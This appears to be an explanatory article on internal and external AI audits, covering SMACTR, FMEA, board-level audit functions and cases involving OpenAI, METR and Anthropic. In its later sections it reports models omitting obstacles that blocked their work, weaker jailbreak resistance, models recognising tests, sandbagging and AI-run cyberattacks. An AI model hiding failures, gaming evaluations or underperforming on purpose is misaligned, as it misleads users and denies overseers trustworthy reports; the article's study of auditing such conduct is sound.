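# Internal and external AI audits: what each contributes and when an internal audit is more useful

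## What are internal and external AI audits?

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds it, against stated criteria. It produces findings based on evidence. The practice comes from older fields such as finance, aviation, medicine and food safety. The developer's own employees carry out an internal audit, while outsiders carry out an external one. Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between the two, and an audit by a hired firm can count as either.

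Some of the best-known AI audits were external. The news organisation ProPublica, for example, examined COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and reported racial bias in its scores. External audits usually start after a system has affected people. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposed a procedure for internal audits, which a company's own staff could carry out before releasing a system.

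### The parts of an audit

In an audit of a tool that screens job applicants, the auditor is whoever does the checking, and the auditee is the company that makes the tool. The criterion might be the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American employment practice that every group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. To gather evidence, the auditor runs the tool on a batch of applications. If it passes 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the finding is that the women's rate is only 60% of the men's, which is below the 80% threshold.

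Few audit criteria are as exact as the four-fifths rule. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) places it at the precise end of a range, with published lists of AI principles at the other end. An auditor who has only "be fair" to work with must first decide what counts as unfair, and the auditee can dispute that choice.

Definitions of an audit also differ in how independent the auditor must be. Birhane and colleagues require only that the auditor work separately from the team that engineered the system, so the auditor may belong to the same company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit in general as a systematic examination by a "qualified party", but reserves the term "frontier AI auditing" for audits by third parties with deep access to non-public information.

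An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do, and is narrower than an audit. *Audit Cards* (2025), a paper on how to report evaluations, describes an evaluation as the test that an auditor runs on the model during an audit. It lists red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, as one form of evaluation. A score of 70% on a set of test questions is an evaluation result, and it becomes evidence in an audit once somebody has stated what score the model needed or what score the company claimed. An audit may also involve no model test, for instance when the auditor reads minutes and interviews staff to learn whether a company followed its own release procedure.

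The meaning of "audit" varies by profession. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), computer scientists mostly use the word for a set of tests on a system's inputs and outputs, while other people use it for a broader check against norms and regulations. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) notes that the international standards body ISO uses "audit" for processes and "evaluation" for products.

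An impact assessment begins with the more open question of what a system might do to people and whether the trade-offs are acceptable. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, describe it as broader and less strictly defined than an audit, and note that the organisation under assessment normally carries it out itself. Canada's federal institutions, for example, must complete a questionnaire before they deploy an automated decision system. It had 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation when Cen and Alur (2024) described it in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. The distinction between impact assessments and audits is not always clear, however. Cen and Alur count the impact assessments required under European data protection law as internal audits.

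### Accountability and assurance

Audits serve two purposes that are easily confused. One is accountability, which means being answerable to others for a system and its effects, with consequences for failure. Raji and colleagues observe in their 2020 paper that an algorithm cannot be accountable because it is not a moral or legal agent. The organisation that builds or deploys the algorithm can be accountable for it.

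Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a claim about a system or its controls is true. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) follows the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, in describing assurance as evidence-backed statements that a company's governance, risk management and controls are effective. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest level, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this in practice.

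Assurance and accountability can exist separately. A confidential report may give a board excellent assurance without making the company answerable to anyone outside it. A newspaper investigation may force a company to answer for a harmful product but establish very little about whether its controls work.

### Who does the checking

The same test can have quite different consequences depending on who runs it. The table sets out the usual arrangements.

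| Who checks | Who pays | Who sees the findings | Who can act on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The building team (team self-check) | The developer, as part of ordinary work | The team and its managers | The team, which can change the system directly |
| Other employees of the developer (internal audit) | The developer | The building team, managers and other internal staff | Product managers and executives, who can delay or abandon a release |
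| A permanent unit separate from management (internal audit function) | The developer | The board, usually through its audit committee, and senior management | The board, which can replace executives |
| An outside body that the developer hires or invites (commissioned external audit) | Usually the developer; sometimes donors or a government | The developer first, then others as contract or law allows | The developer; customers and regulators if the findings reach them |
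| Researchers, journalists or campaigners without a contract (unsolicited external audit) | Universities, newsrooms, charities and their donors | Anyone, after publication | The developer, often under pressure; regulators, courts and customers |
| A public authority | Mostly taxpayers | The authority and the auditee; sometimes the public | The authority, within its legal powers |

The payment column shows who pays the auditor, which affects the auditor's independence, meaning freedom from the auditee's interests, pay and pressure. The developer's own employees are never fully independent. Outside auditors commissioned by the developer are more independent, but they may want the developer to hire them again.

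An auditor's access is everything the auditor may see and use. It can range from a model's outputs alone to its weights (the numbers that training sets inside the model), training data, records and staff. Auditors further from the team that built the model generally have less access. The team itself has nearly all of it, while a journalist may have only what any customer can see.

Whether an audit is published depends on the terms of the engagement. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires an independent bias audit and a public summary of it. For frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues suggest full reports for boards, executives and in some cases regulators, with shortened or redacted versions for everyone else. A public authority can also impose penalties. Cen and Alur put the maximum fine for severe breaches of European data protection law at €20 million or 4% of annual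 worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Remediation, which means correcting a fault and checking that the correction works, normally falls to the developer, because outsiders can make inaction expensive but cannot retrain the model themselves.

### Conflicting uses of "internal"

Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, distinguishes two senses of "internal audit". In corporate governance, it means a specific unit that evaluates a company's risk management, control and governance, is independent of senior management and reports to the board. Elsewhere, it means any audit by people inside the organisation, regardless of what they examine or who reads the result. A machine-learning team that tests a colleague's image classifier for bias is doing an internal audit only in the second sense.

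Birhane and colleagues define an internal auditor as one who has a contractual relationship with the audit target, and an external auditor as one who does not. They therefore count a hired outside firm as internal, including the "independent auditors" whom very large online platforms must engage under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Cen and Alur, writing in the same year, listed those auditors as external. In their scheme, an internal auditor comes from within the organisation, an external auditor is an independent party that the organisation hires, and a third-party auditor is an outsider whom it has not hired, such as a regulator or a journalist.

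Labels by "party" were meant to be more exact, but they also conflict. In the version that *Outsider Oversight* calls conventional, a company conducts a first-party audit of its own products. A second-party audit comes from a contractual counterparty, such as a public agency buying the system, or from someone the counterparty hires. A third-party audit comes from an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose, such as the non-profit that Facebook engaged to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. This convention does not count investigations by journalists and academics as audits.

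*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) assigns the labels differently. It classes audits by the developer's contractors, including the large accounting firms, as second-party, and only those by organisations without a contract as third-party. *FLARE-AI* (2026) uses the same division into in-house, contracted and independent work. *Pragmatic auditing* reserves "first-party" for the team building the system and calls a check by another team in the same organisation second-party. Facebook's non-profit therefore counts as a third party in one scheme and a second party in another.

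One case shows how much these choices matter. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that studies advanced AI agents, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the model, its raw chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering) and answers to a questionnaire on risk. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the account before METR published it. METR called the work an independent external evaluation. METR reports on its website that it has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it uses significant free access to their models.

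METR is external by Schuett's test, because it is not part of OpenAI, but internal by the contract test of Birhane and colleagues, as Schuett himself notes about METR's earlier work. The non-disclosure agreement would also make METR's evaluation second-party under the definitions in *Addressing the regulatory gap* and *FLARE-AI*, but third-party under the one in *Pragmatic auditing*. METR doesn't fit neatly into Cen and Alur's scheme, because their external auditor is hired and METR takes no fee. The contract test can even make METR internal for one report and external for another, since METR's *Evaluation reports* marks its August 2025 test of GPT-5 as a partnership and its June 2025 test of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as having no company involvement.

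Such tests may not amount to audits. In a statement about its early work, METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies, it lacked the access for a proper evaluation, and there was no formal expectation that the results would inform release decisions. METR had more access in the 2026 test, when it worked with the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas it had worked only with earlier versions of GPT-4. OpenAI still had to approve what METR published.

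The contract test has some merit, since a company can silence a contractor as well as an employee. But it also groups an engineer whose manager sets her salary with an outside firm that has forty other clients, and the two face very different pressures. It is clearer to ask first whether the developer employs the auditor, and then whether the developer invited the audit. From here on, "internal audit" means an audit by employees of the developer who did not build the system, and "internal audit function" keeps its corporate sense. An audit by an outsider whom the developer hires or invites, paid or not, is a commissioned external audit, and one by an outsider with no contract is an unsolicited external audit. METR's work on Sol counts as commissioned and its work on DeepSeek as unsolicited, although both are strictly evaluations that an audit could draw on.

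### The Three Lines Model

Large companies often divide responsibility for risk using the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model. The first line makes and delivers the product and is responsible for managing its risks. At an AI developer, this would include the researchers who train a model and the engineers who release it. The second line, such as a risk or compliance team, gives the first line expert help but also monitors and challenges it. The third line, internal audit, stays out of core operations and gives the board independent assurance about how well the other two do their jobs.

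Boards need an internal audit function because most of their members work part-time and depend on executives for information. Schuett, who wants frontier developers to adopt the function, describes two reports that reach the board by different routes. The chief risk officer reports how large the risks are, while the chief audit executive reports how far the board should trust that estimate and might warn that the method behind it is flawed.

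The third line can also test the other two directly. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) suggests that the third line could engage a red team, before or after a model's release, to check whether the first two lines had missed any important risk. External auditors and supervisory authorities are outside all three lines and are even more independent.

An internal audit in the everyday sense may not come from the third line. A team of employees that reviews a product and reports to its managers looks more like the second line. The defining feature of the third line is that it reports to the board. Its auditors don't have to be employees, since a company may outsource the function in part or entirely, as Gomez and colleagues explain.

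### What internal audits are for

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists the purposes that the literature usually gives for internal audits. One is quality assurance, in which auditors check source code, training data and model quality, and use the results to improve the risk assessment of a product the company is considering releasing. Another is to help developers make a system more trustworthy over successive versions. Internal audits are also meant to check compliance with outside regulations and limit damage to the company's reputation.

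Most of this is useful to the company even if nobody else hears of it. That helps explain why, as Verma and colleagues report, outside stakeholders and the general public do not regard internal audits as credible or independent. Companies rarely share the results, and because their methods differ, outsiders cannot easily tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. In their 2020 paper, Raji and colleagues expected internal audits to produce documents that third parties could use in their own audits, but this depends on whether the company is willing to share them.

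## How does an internal audit work while a system is being built?

Raji and colleagues call their pre-release procedure SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Every stage produces at least one artifact, meaning a document or record.

Much of SMACTR comes from older industries. Its checklists and its method for listing possible failures in advance come from aerospace engineering, and its interviews with staff come from financial auditing. The design history file, a running record of a device's development, comes from medical device makers, whom American federal law requires to control and document their designs. Raji and colleagues describe the resulting process as "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and think the slowness is necessary now that algorithms are entering high-stakes work.

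They demonstrate the procedure on a fictional consultancy, Company X, which builds AI systems for clients and has adopted five principles: transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. One fictional client, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., wants a model that recognises smiles and triggers the camera in its photo booths. The other, also fictional, wants a tool that screens for child abuse, similar to tools that researchers and journalists had already studied in real child-welfare offices.

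### Scoping

The product team gives the auditors a requirements document describing what the client wants and a statement of the principles that the product must follow. The auditors do little work on the system itself at this stage. They list its intended uses, look for similar products inside the company or at competitors, and write a social impact assessment and an ethical review. The assessment covers the harm that the system could do to people's health, rights or communities, and how severe that harm would be in this setting. In the ethical review, the auditors use the assessment to judge whether the project fits the company's principles.

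Raji and colleagues want an internal review board to examine each proposal and record its views. The review should include independent subject experts and people from marginalised groups, because developers find it hard to see their own assumptions. Raji and colleagues also suggest asking reviewers, after they give a first opinion, whether they might later have reason to regret it.

The photo booth looks nearly harmless at this point, since at worst the camera doesn't respond to some customers and annoys them. An error by the child-abuse tool could contribute to a child's death or separate a family. Scoping therefore determines where the auditors will look for harm. It can also inform how much work they do, since a company can run SMACTR in full or in a lighter form.

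### Mapping

Next, the auditors find out who is building the system and how. They draw up a map of the people involved, a contact list, a diagram of the development process and an overview of the engineering, which is especially useful when several models feed into one product. They also read any records of earlier versions.

The auditors then interview engineers and managers, because decisions that make sense to separate teams can cause trouble when combined. At Happy-Go-Lucky, one engineer might choose a set of training photographs because it is easy to obtain, while another sets the camera to fire only when the model is very confident. Together, these choices could exclude customers whose faces are rare in the photographs.

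Interviews can also uncover moral choices in a tool's technical settings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child-abuse hotline receives 1,000 reports, 20 of which concern children in serious danger, and uses a tool to flag reports for investigation. At one setting, the tool flags 300 reports and catches 19 of the 20 children, so staff also investigate 281 other families. At a stricter setting, it flags 100 reports and catches 16 children. The stricter setting spares 197 families an investigation but misses three more children in danger. Deciding which setting is better requires a moral judgment that can't be made from an accuracy score. Raji and colleagues want auditors to record such choices and the values behind them, because otherwise an engineer may make the choice without anybody noticing.

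### Failure modes and effects analysis

During mapping, the auditors also begin a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a method safety engineers use to look for foreseeable failures in a design. They list the ways the product could fail (the failure modes) and how each failure would affect people (the effects). They start with known problems in similar models and datasets, which they collect from published research, technical documents and the staff. They then rank the failures so they can test the most important ones first.

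Raji and colleagues expect the photo booth to fail mainly for people who express themselves differently. These include some autistic customers, people from cultures with other norms about smiling, and anyone who wants a serious portrait.

The invented scores below illustrate how the ranking works, though Raji and colleagues use no numerical scale. Severity runs from 1 (a brief annoyance) to 5 (serious, lasting harm), and likelihood from 1 (rare) to 5 (in most sessions). The priority score is severity multiplied by likelihood.

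| Failure of the photo booth | Severity | Likelihood | Priority score | Order of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera repeatedly ignores smiling customers from some groups | 3 | 4 | 12 | First |
| An intruder obtains stored pictures of faces | 5 | 2 | 10 | Second |
| The camera fires while a customer is talking | 1 | 5 | 5 | Third |

The most frequent failure ranks last because it does little harm. If the engineers retrained the model and, after new tests, lowered the likelihood rating for ignored customers from 4 to 2, that failure's score would drop to 6 and the stolen pictures would become the most urgent problem.

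This scoring is crude, because a rare error by the child-abuse tool that leads to a death would score 5 × 1 = 5, the same as a camera that takes a picture when a customer is talking. An auditor would therefore be wise to test every failure of the highest severity, whatever its score. Engineers in other industries often multiply by a third number for how hard a failure is to detect before it causes harm, which can change the order. If ignored customers scored 2 for difficulty of detection and stolen pictures scored 4, the totals would be 24 and 40, and the auditors would start with the pictures.

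SMACTR sorts risks into high, middle and low by their likelihood and severity. This avoids false precision, though two auditors may still disagree about where a risk belongs. FMEA can also only rank failures that somebody has thought of. Critics say that purely risk-based governance misses the largest effects of new technology, with the 2008 financial crisis as an example. Raji and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and therefore want auditors to add open "what if" questions about how people will use the system.

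### Artifact collection

Before testing, the auditors gather the documents that the product team should already have written, using a checklist to see what is missing. Raji and colleagues warn that yes-or-no checklists encourage box-ticking, and prefer questions that make engineers describe what they did. Documents are often scattered across teams or do not exist. The auditors may then require the team to write them after the fact, or write them themselves.

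The most important documents here are model cards and datasheets. A model card describes how the team built a trained model, what it is for, how well it performs for different groups of people, and where it might fail. A datasheet describes a dataset, including how its creators collected it and whether it contains information about people. Before working on SMACTR, Margaret Mitchell led the paper that proposed model cards, and Timnit Gebru led the one that proposed datasheets.

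The smile detector's model card includes a warning that clients might misuse the detector by treating a smile as proof that somebody is happy. The datasheet covers CelebA, a real collection of celebrity photographs that Company X uses to train the detector. The collection looks fairly balanced by gender, with about 58% women and 42% men. However, about 78% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under, and roughly 86% have lighter skin while 14% have darker skin.

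An imbalance like this can hide a fault. If the detector recognised 98% of smiles in the larger skin-tone group but only 80% in the smaller one, its overall score on photographs with the same imbalance would still be above 95%. The datasheet cannot show that the detector has this fault, but it gives the auditors a reason to measure the groups separately. Once the checklist is complete, the auditors can begin testing.

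### Testing

The auditors now test the system themselves, starting with the failures that ranked highest in the FMEA. They do much of this through adversarial testing, choosing inputs that are likely to make the system fail. For the smile detector, they might use pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as the person's apparent age, and see whether the result changes. They also test combinations of characteristics, because a model that works for older people and for women may still fail for older women.

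The child-abuse tool needs different tests. The auditors run it on profiles of varied families and check whether its scores vary with race or social class. Removing race and class from the data would not rule this out, because a postcode or a history of welfare payments can act as a proxy for either.

This stage produces the test results and an ethical risk analysis chart. The auditors estimate each failure's likelihood from how often it occurred in the tests, and take its severity from the impact assessment and the interviews. Privacy is a concern for both products because one uses data about children and the other uses faces. In the example, the smile detector also performs worse for underrepresented groups, which conflicts with Company X's fairness principle. This fault is serious enough to delay the product, which seemed harmless during scoping.

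### Reflection

The auditors compare the results with the principles from the scoping stage and finish the risk analysis. They and the engineers then write a plan for correcting the faults. The documents go into an algorithmic design history file, and the auditors use it to write a summary report for the company's leaders.

Company X can fix the photo booth. It could train a new version on more varied faces and treat a smile as a popular pose rather than a sign of emotion. It could also leave the automatic trigger off until a customer turns it on, and explain on the screen how the booth stores pictures. Raji and colleagues think the company could then go ahead with confidence.

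Before continuing with the child-abuse detection tool, the company must ask whether anybody should use an algorithm for this purpose and whether its own team can carry out the plan for reducing the risks. If the answer to either question is no, it may pause or cancel the project. A good result on one accuracy test would not be enough to justify continuing, because the doubts concern the tool's purpose as well as its performance.

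SMACTR's auditors inform this decision but cannot veto it. A company can give its checks more force. For example, in September 2026 OpenAI described "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" for its model GPT-6 Astra. Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and "blocking" implies that employees had to wait for the process to finish before using the model. The force of such a process depends on who can overrule a bad result. If the executive responsible for the launch date can do so, the auditors are only advisers, as they are in SMACTR.

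### Repeated quality checks

An internal audit's most practical contribution is the chance to find a fault, change the product and test it again. Retesting is particularly important for machine learning because what a model learns from some examples can affect how it handles others. Engineers say that "changing anything changes everything". New photographs that help the smile detector with older customers may make it worse with children, so the auditors need to repeat the tests it had already passed.

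OpenAI's work on two models released in November 2026 is a real example of part of this cycle. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user who asks for an analysis of three files could therefore receive a confident report that covers only two and doesn't mention the third was missing.

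OpenAI responded by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, and reports that these substantially reduce the omissions. The instructions do not change the model itself, so a business that runs GPT-6.2 Astra in its own software may need similar instructions and a new test. They also do not eliminate the omissions, so whoever approves the release needs to know how many remain and how many are tolerable.

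OpenAI can notice such a decline only if it gives similar tests to successive models. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which accompanies the release and describes the models' tests and safeguards, has a page on a test called Blocker Deception. The same test appears in OpenAI's update from the previous month, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). That update also includes a test called Broken Search Tool, which the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had listed in September.

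OpenAI also made a correction for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. It found that the GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks less well than before, and it adjusted the boundary at which the models refuse high-risk requests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a detailed blog review of the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's plain reporting of the problem but notes that the adjustment only partly mitigated it.

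Mowshowitz is also less reassured than OpenAI by the steady scores on the other alignment tests. He expects tests to become more misleading and the challenges to grow harder as models improve, so he takes an unchanged score to mean that OpenAI is falling behind. One of his reasons is that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. This is a serious problem for any cycle of testing and correction, because a model that scores better on a second test may have improved or may have become better at spotting the test.

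OpenAI's tests are evaluations, which an internal audit could use as evidence. A team checking its own model can find a fault, change the model and retest it in the same way, but the people who built the model are more likely to share the assumptions that caused the fault.

### Turning a principle into a test

A product can work reliably and still break company policy. Raji and colleagues compare this to a power plant that runs without interruption but pollutes its surroundings. Ordinary quality checks might pass the smile detector on its overall accuracy, but auditors applying the fairness principle have to examine whom its errors affect.

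To make fairness testable for the photo booth, the auditors could start with the claim that the camera should respond equally well to all customers. They would then choose a measurement, such as the share of smiling people the camera photographs within five seconds, and decide which groups to compare. They would also need a threshold. If Company X required at least 95% in every group, the detector with 98% for one group and 80% for another would fail, even though its overall average is above 95%.

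Setting a threshold is the hardest part, and SMACTR does not supply one. Raji and colleagues expect engineers to ask how close to equal the results must be. They point out that safety engineers usually define how much risk they will tolerate, and they hope that similar standards will develop for ethical risks. Until then, each company has to choose its own threshold, and it should do so before seeing the results, because a team that has already measured 80% will be tempted to decide that 80% is acceptable.

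OpenAI's system cards also narrow a general aim to particular tests. Its October update places the tests Blocker Deception and Broken Search Tool under the heading "Avoiding Deceptive Interactions with Users". Testers can check whether a model admitted that a file was missing more easily than they can agree on whether it is honest. However, a model may pass both tests and still deceive users in some other way.

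Auditors can also check whether the development process followed company policy. SMACTR's design checklist lets them see, before anyone examines the finished model, whether the team completed the required steps and documents. A team that skipped a required privacy review, for example, has broken the policy even if the product turns out to be harmless.

### Names and records

The stakeholder map records who worked on the product and what each contributed. The design history file lets a later reader reconstruct the main decisions. If customers complain six months after the photo booths open, Company X can find out who chose CelebA, who read the datasheet and who approved the launch. Without these records, every team can plausibly say another team was responsible.

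Recording names is only a baseline for accountability. The company can use the record to find out whom to question, but the record does not oblige anyone to answer. The named engineer may also take the blame for a deadline that an executive imposed. The records should therefore include the people who approved the product and any advice they rejected.

Raji and colleagues add that producing the records can teach staff to think about a system's effects. They also want auditors to use what they learn to recommend changes to the whole development process. If three products in a row arrive without datasheets, correcting a single product won't fix the company's problem.

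### Objections to SMACTR

One objection is that the company judges its product against principles it chose. It can leave out an inconvenient principle or word one so loosely that nothing could violate it. Raji and colleagues concede that critics find AI principles vague and that such principles provide little accountability, but defend them as a starting point in the absence of formal, universal standards. This is a reasonable answer for a company that takes its principles seriously, because the audit forces it to specify what they require, though it doesn't address principles the company never adopted.

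Raji and colleagues also leave the company to decide which products to audit, and SMACTR begins once someone has judged an audit necessary. A firm could therefore audit its photo booths carefully and never audit its child-abuse screening tool. A written rule requiring audits for certain uses would reduce this danger.

The auditors' own incentives are a related worry. Raji and colleagues accept that internal auditors "necessarily share an organizational interest" with the people they audit, and that an audit can become an exercise in managing the company's reputation. Their main safeguard is a fixed procedure. They cite tax research in which surveys suggest that companies respect an audit's results more when the auditors follow an established method. A fixed procedure makes it harder to skip an awkward test quietly, but it cannot stop an auditor from underrating a risk because the product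 is about to launch. Raji and colleagues do not claim that procedures are enough. They mention the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a reminder that safety work is never finished, and warn that competing business interests can compromise safety standards.

A company's own figures are hard to judge from outside, as an episode at OpenAI shows. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra and found that OpenAI had changed five of the reported measurements on the same day. The hallucination rate, or how often a model states falsehoods, fell from 4.2% to 2%. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol also fell, from 12.2% to 9.4%, so Astra's rate went from about a third of Sol's to about a fifth. OpenAI said it made the corrections so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the available model's performance. That may well be true, and companies should correct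 their mistakes, but readers of the announcement could see only that the numbers had changed. A good design history file would also show who made each change and why.

Finally, Company X and its clients are fictional. Raji and colleagues published templates and a worked example for the photo booth, which show how an audit would proceed but not how many faults it would catch. The methods have long been used in aviation and medicine, but in 2020 Raji and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had applied FMEA to the ethical risks of a large AI product. Harm from a biased score is harder to count than failures of a sticking valve, because it may take years to appear and the company may never learn of it. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra found real faults, but they correspond mainly to SMACTR's testing stage and provide little evidence about the value of the interviews, impact assessments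 and checklists around it. To measure that value, a company would have to run the full procedure on some products and only the tests on others, then compare the faults that surfaced after launch.

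## What does an internal audit function that reports to the board add?

SMACTR's auditors give their report to company leaders, some of whom may want the product launched soon. An internal audit function reports to the board of directors instead. It also has a broader scope. Its auditors examine whether the company's methods for finding and controlling risk work, and they look at a single model mainly to see how those methods perform.

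### How it differs from a self-check and a safety team

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. The team that trained the model gives it a set of hacking tasks and records a low score. The company's safety team reviews the score, asks for harder tasks and advises executives on safeguards. An internal auditor would ask how the company chose the tasks, how hard the testers tried to elicit dangerous behaviour, and whether anyone changed the pass mark after seeing the result. The auditor would then tell the board how much it can rely on the score.

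A safety team is badly placed to audit a company's safety work because it designs many of the tests and safeguards that need checking. OpenAI's arrangements show what is missing without an internal auditor. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends next steps to executives. A board committee can review the executives' decisions, and the board can reverse them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' published policies for managing catastrophic risks. It gave OpenAI 90% for the advisory group, 90% for the board committee and 0% for internal audit. The committee can demand reports from OpenAI's leadership, but an internal audit function would give it information that the leadership does not control.

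Schuett calls the board's dependence on executives a principal-agent problem, because the board is legally responsible for overseeing risk but the executives may tell it only what it wants to hear. He gives the example of OpenAI's board, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Board members reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information and even lied to them. Schuett does not claim that an audit function would have changed the outcome, and an audit of risk controls might not have covered the matters in dispute.

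### What the auditors could catch

Schuett gives four reasons why a developer's own evaluations may mislead it. One is that the developer may never have tested for a certain capability. Internal auditors could examine how the company decides what to test, and ask through an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum what other developers test for. Another is that laboratory results may not show how a model will behave in use. Auditors could try to predict later results from early ones, which would help decision-makers judge how much weight to give the tests.

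Internal auditors could also help because the people who test a model during training have often built it and want to release it. Auditors could sit in on discussions of the results and challenge interpretations that are too favorable. Finally, a model might hide its abilities during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Auditors with enough technical skill could test for this themselves, much as Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team looks for ways the company's alignment methods could fail.

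Schuett also wants auditors to check security, for instance by hiring an outside red team, and to check whether the company follows its own safety framework. When he wrote, the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all included commitments to pause if safeguards were too weak for a model's capabilities. A pause is extremely expensive, so the people judging the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate. Auditors who attend the meetings, interview staff and read the documents have some chance of noticing when a company claims to follow its framework but doesn't. But they can only hold a company to commitments it still makes. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic removed its unilateral pause commitments in the third version of its policy and published a long explanation.

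Some weaknesses concern the company more than the model. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, an article on Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, considers monitoring to be the company's weak point. Anthropic has warned investors that its monitoring does not cover all deployments, and that it may lose visibility into its own processes as its model Claude writes most of its code. A board could see excellent test scores for every model and still not know about either problem.

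### A contact point for whistleblowers

Schuett imagines an engineer who is convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power. The research lead wants to release the model anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. Internal auditors could take the engineer's report to the board without going through management. Because the auditors work within the company, the engineer could also show them material that would be dangerous to publish. Schuett acknowledges that this is not a typical role for internal audit.

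Past scandals suggest that such reports would be valuable. Gadinis observes that insiders knew about the problems well before outsiders did in cases from Equity Funding, an insurance fraud exposed in 1973, to the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022.

Anthropic already has part of this arrangement. The policy that Stelling and colleagues reviewed commits the company to letting staff report breaches anonymously to its Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include approving training and deployment decisions. Reports about the officer's conduct can go to board members. An internal audit function would let staff report to someone who doesn't approve releases, though it would be little help to an employee who thinks the board is at fault.

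### The working cycle

A Chief Audit Executive runs the function, proposes what to audit and reports the results to the board. Gomez and colleagues describe the stages of this work, with invented examples for a frontier AI developer.

The auditors first read the company's strategy, board papers, safety framework and public commitments to learn its goals and how much risk it accepts. They then list the risks in a register, rank them by likelihood and impact, and record whether each is rising. In the sample register, theft of model weights by a state scores 15, an evaluation that misses a dangerous capability scores 10, and misuse of an unreleased model by insiders scores 8.

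Next, the auditors list everything they could audit, which the profession calls the audit universe. For each risk, they trace the steps that lead to harm and mark the controls that could interrupt them. For a cyberattack, these controls include the test for hacking ability, the classifier (a filter that blocks harmful outputs), user monitoring, incident response and the decision to deploy the model.

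The Chief Audit Executive turns this list into a plan, usually for the coming year, and the board or one of its committees approves it. The sample plan gives 100 days to the hacking evaluation in the first quarter, 100 to the classifier in the second and 80 to incident response in the third. Board approval partly answers an objection to SMACTR, that managers could order careful audits of harmless products and never submit a dangerous one. Here the auditors start from the largest risks, and managers cannot remove an awkward subject without the board knowing.

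The auditors check whether a control is well designed and whether it works in practice. For example, a rule that two people must approve any access to the weights may be well designed but still fail because colleagues approve each other's requests without reading them. The auditors report to both management and the board.

In one sample finding, rated medium, the company deleted records of flagged conversations before anyone could investigate an incident. The auditors recommend keeping records of flagged sessions for a set period, such as 90 days. The report also lists management's response, a deadline and the responsible team. The auditors later ask for evidence that the team has corrected the problem.

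The plan can go out of date. In August 2025, Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which people used its model but still closely directed the operations. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend that frontier developers revise the plan during the year, which costs far less than more audits.

### Models, systems and governance

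Gomez and colleagues divide the possible subjects into three levels. The ratings below are their judgments, and nobody has yet measured these differences at an AI developer.

| Level | What the auditors examine | How fast findings go stale | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous capabilities, the accuracy of evaluations, classifiers | Fast | High | High |
| System | Access controls, protection of weights, monitoring, incident response | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
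| Governance | Who makes decisions, what the board learns, how staff raise concerns | Slowly | Low | Low |

Findings about models become outdated fastest because both the model and its attackers keep changing. An auditor may confirm that a classifier blocks every known jailbreak, only for a user to invent a new one the next day. The developer may also retrain or replace the model. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of roughly 110 days between major releases, so about three could follow within a year of an audit.

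Logging and access controls change more slowly because engineers usually have to decide to change them. A board committee's powers may stay the same for years. But rapid growth can disrupt reporting lines, as when Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025.

An audit finding can stay valid for a long time without being informative. Before its data breach in 2017, the credit agency Equifax had documented risk registers and procedures for handling incidents, but it left known vulnerabilities unpatched and attackers exploited them. An audit of governance alone could have rated the company well. System audits are also limited, since they can establish whether staff would detect a jailbreak but not how often jailbreaks succeed. Model audits measure the danger more directly but don't protect against theft of the weights. Combining all three levels gives the best coverage but costs the most.

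### Who does the work

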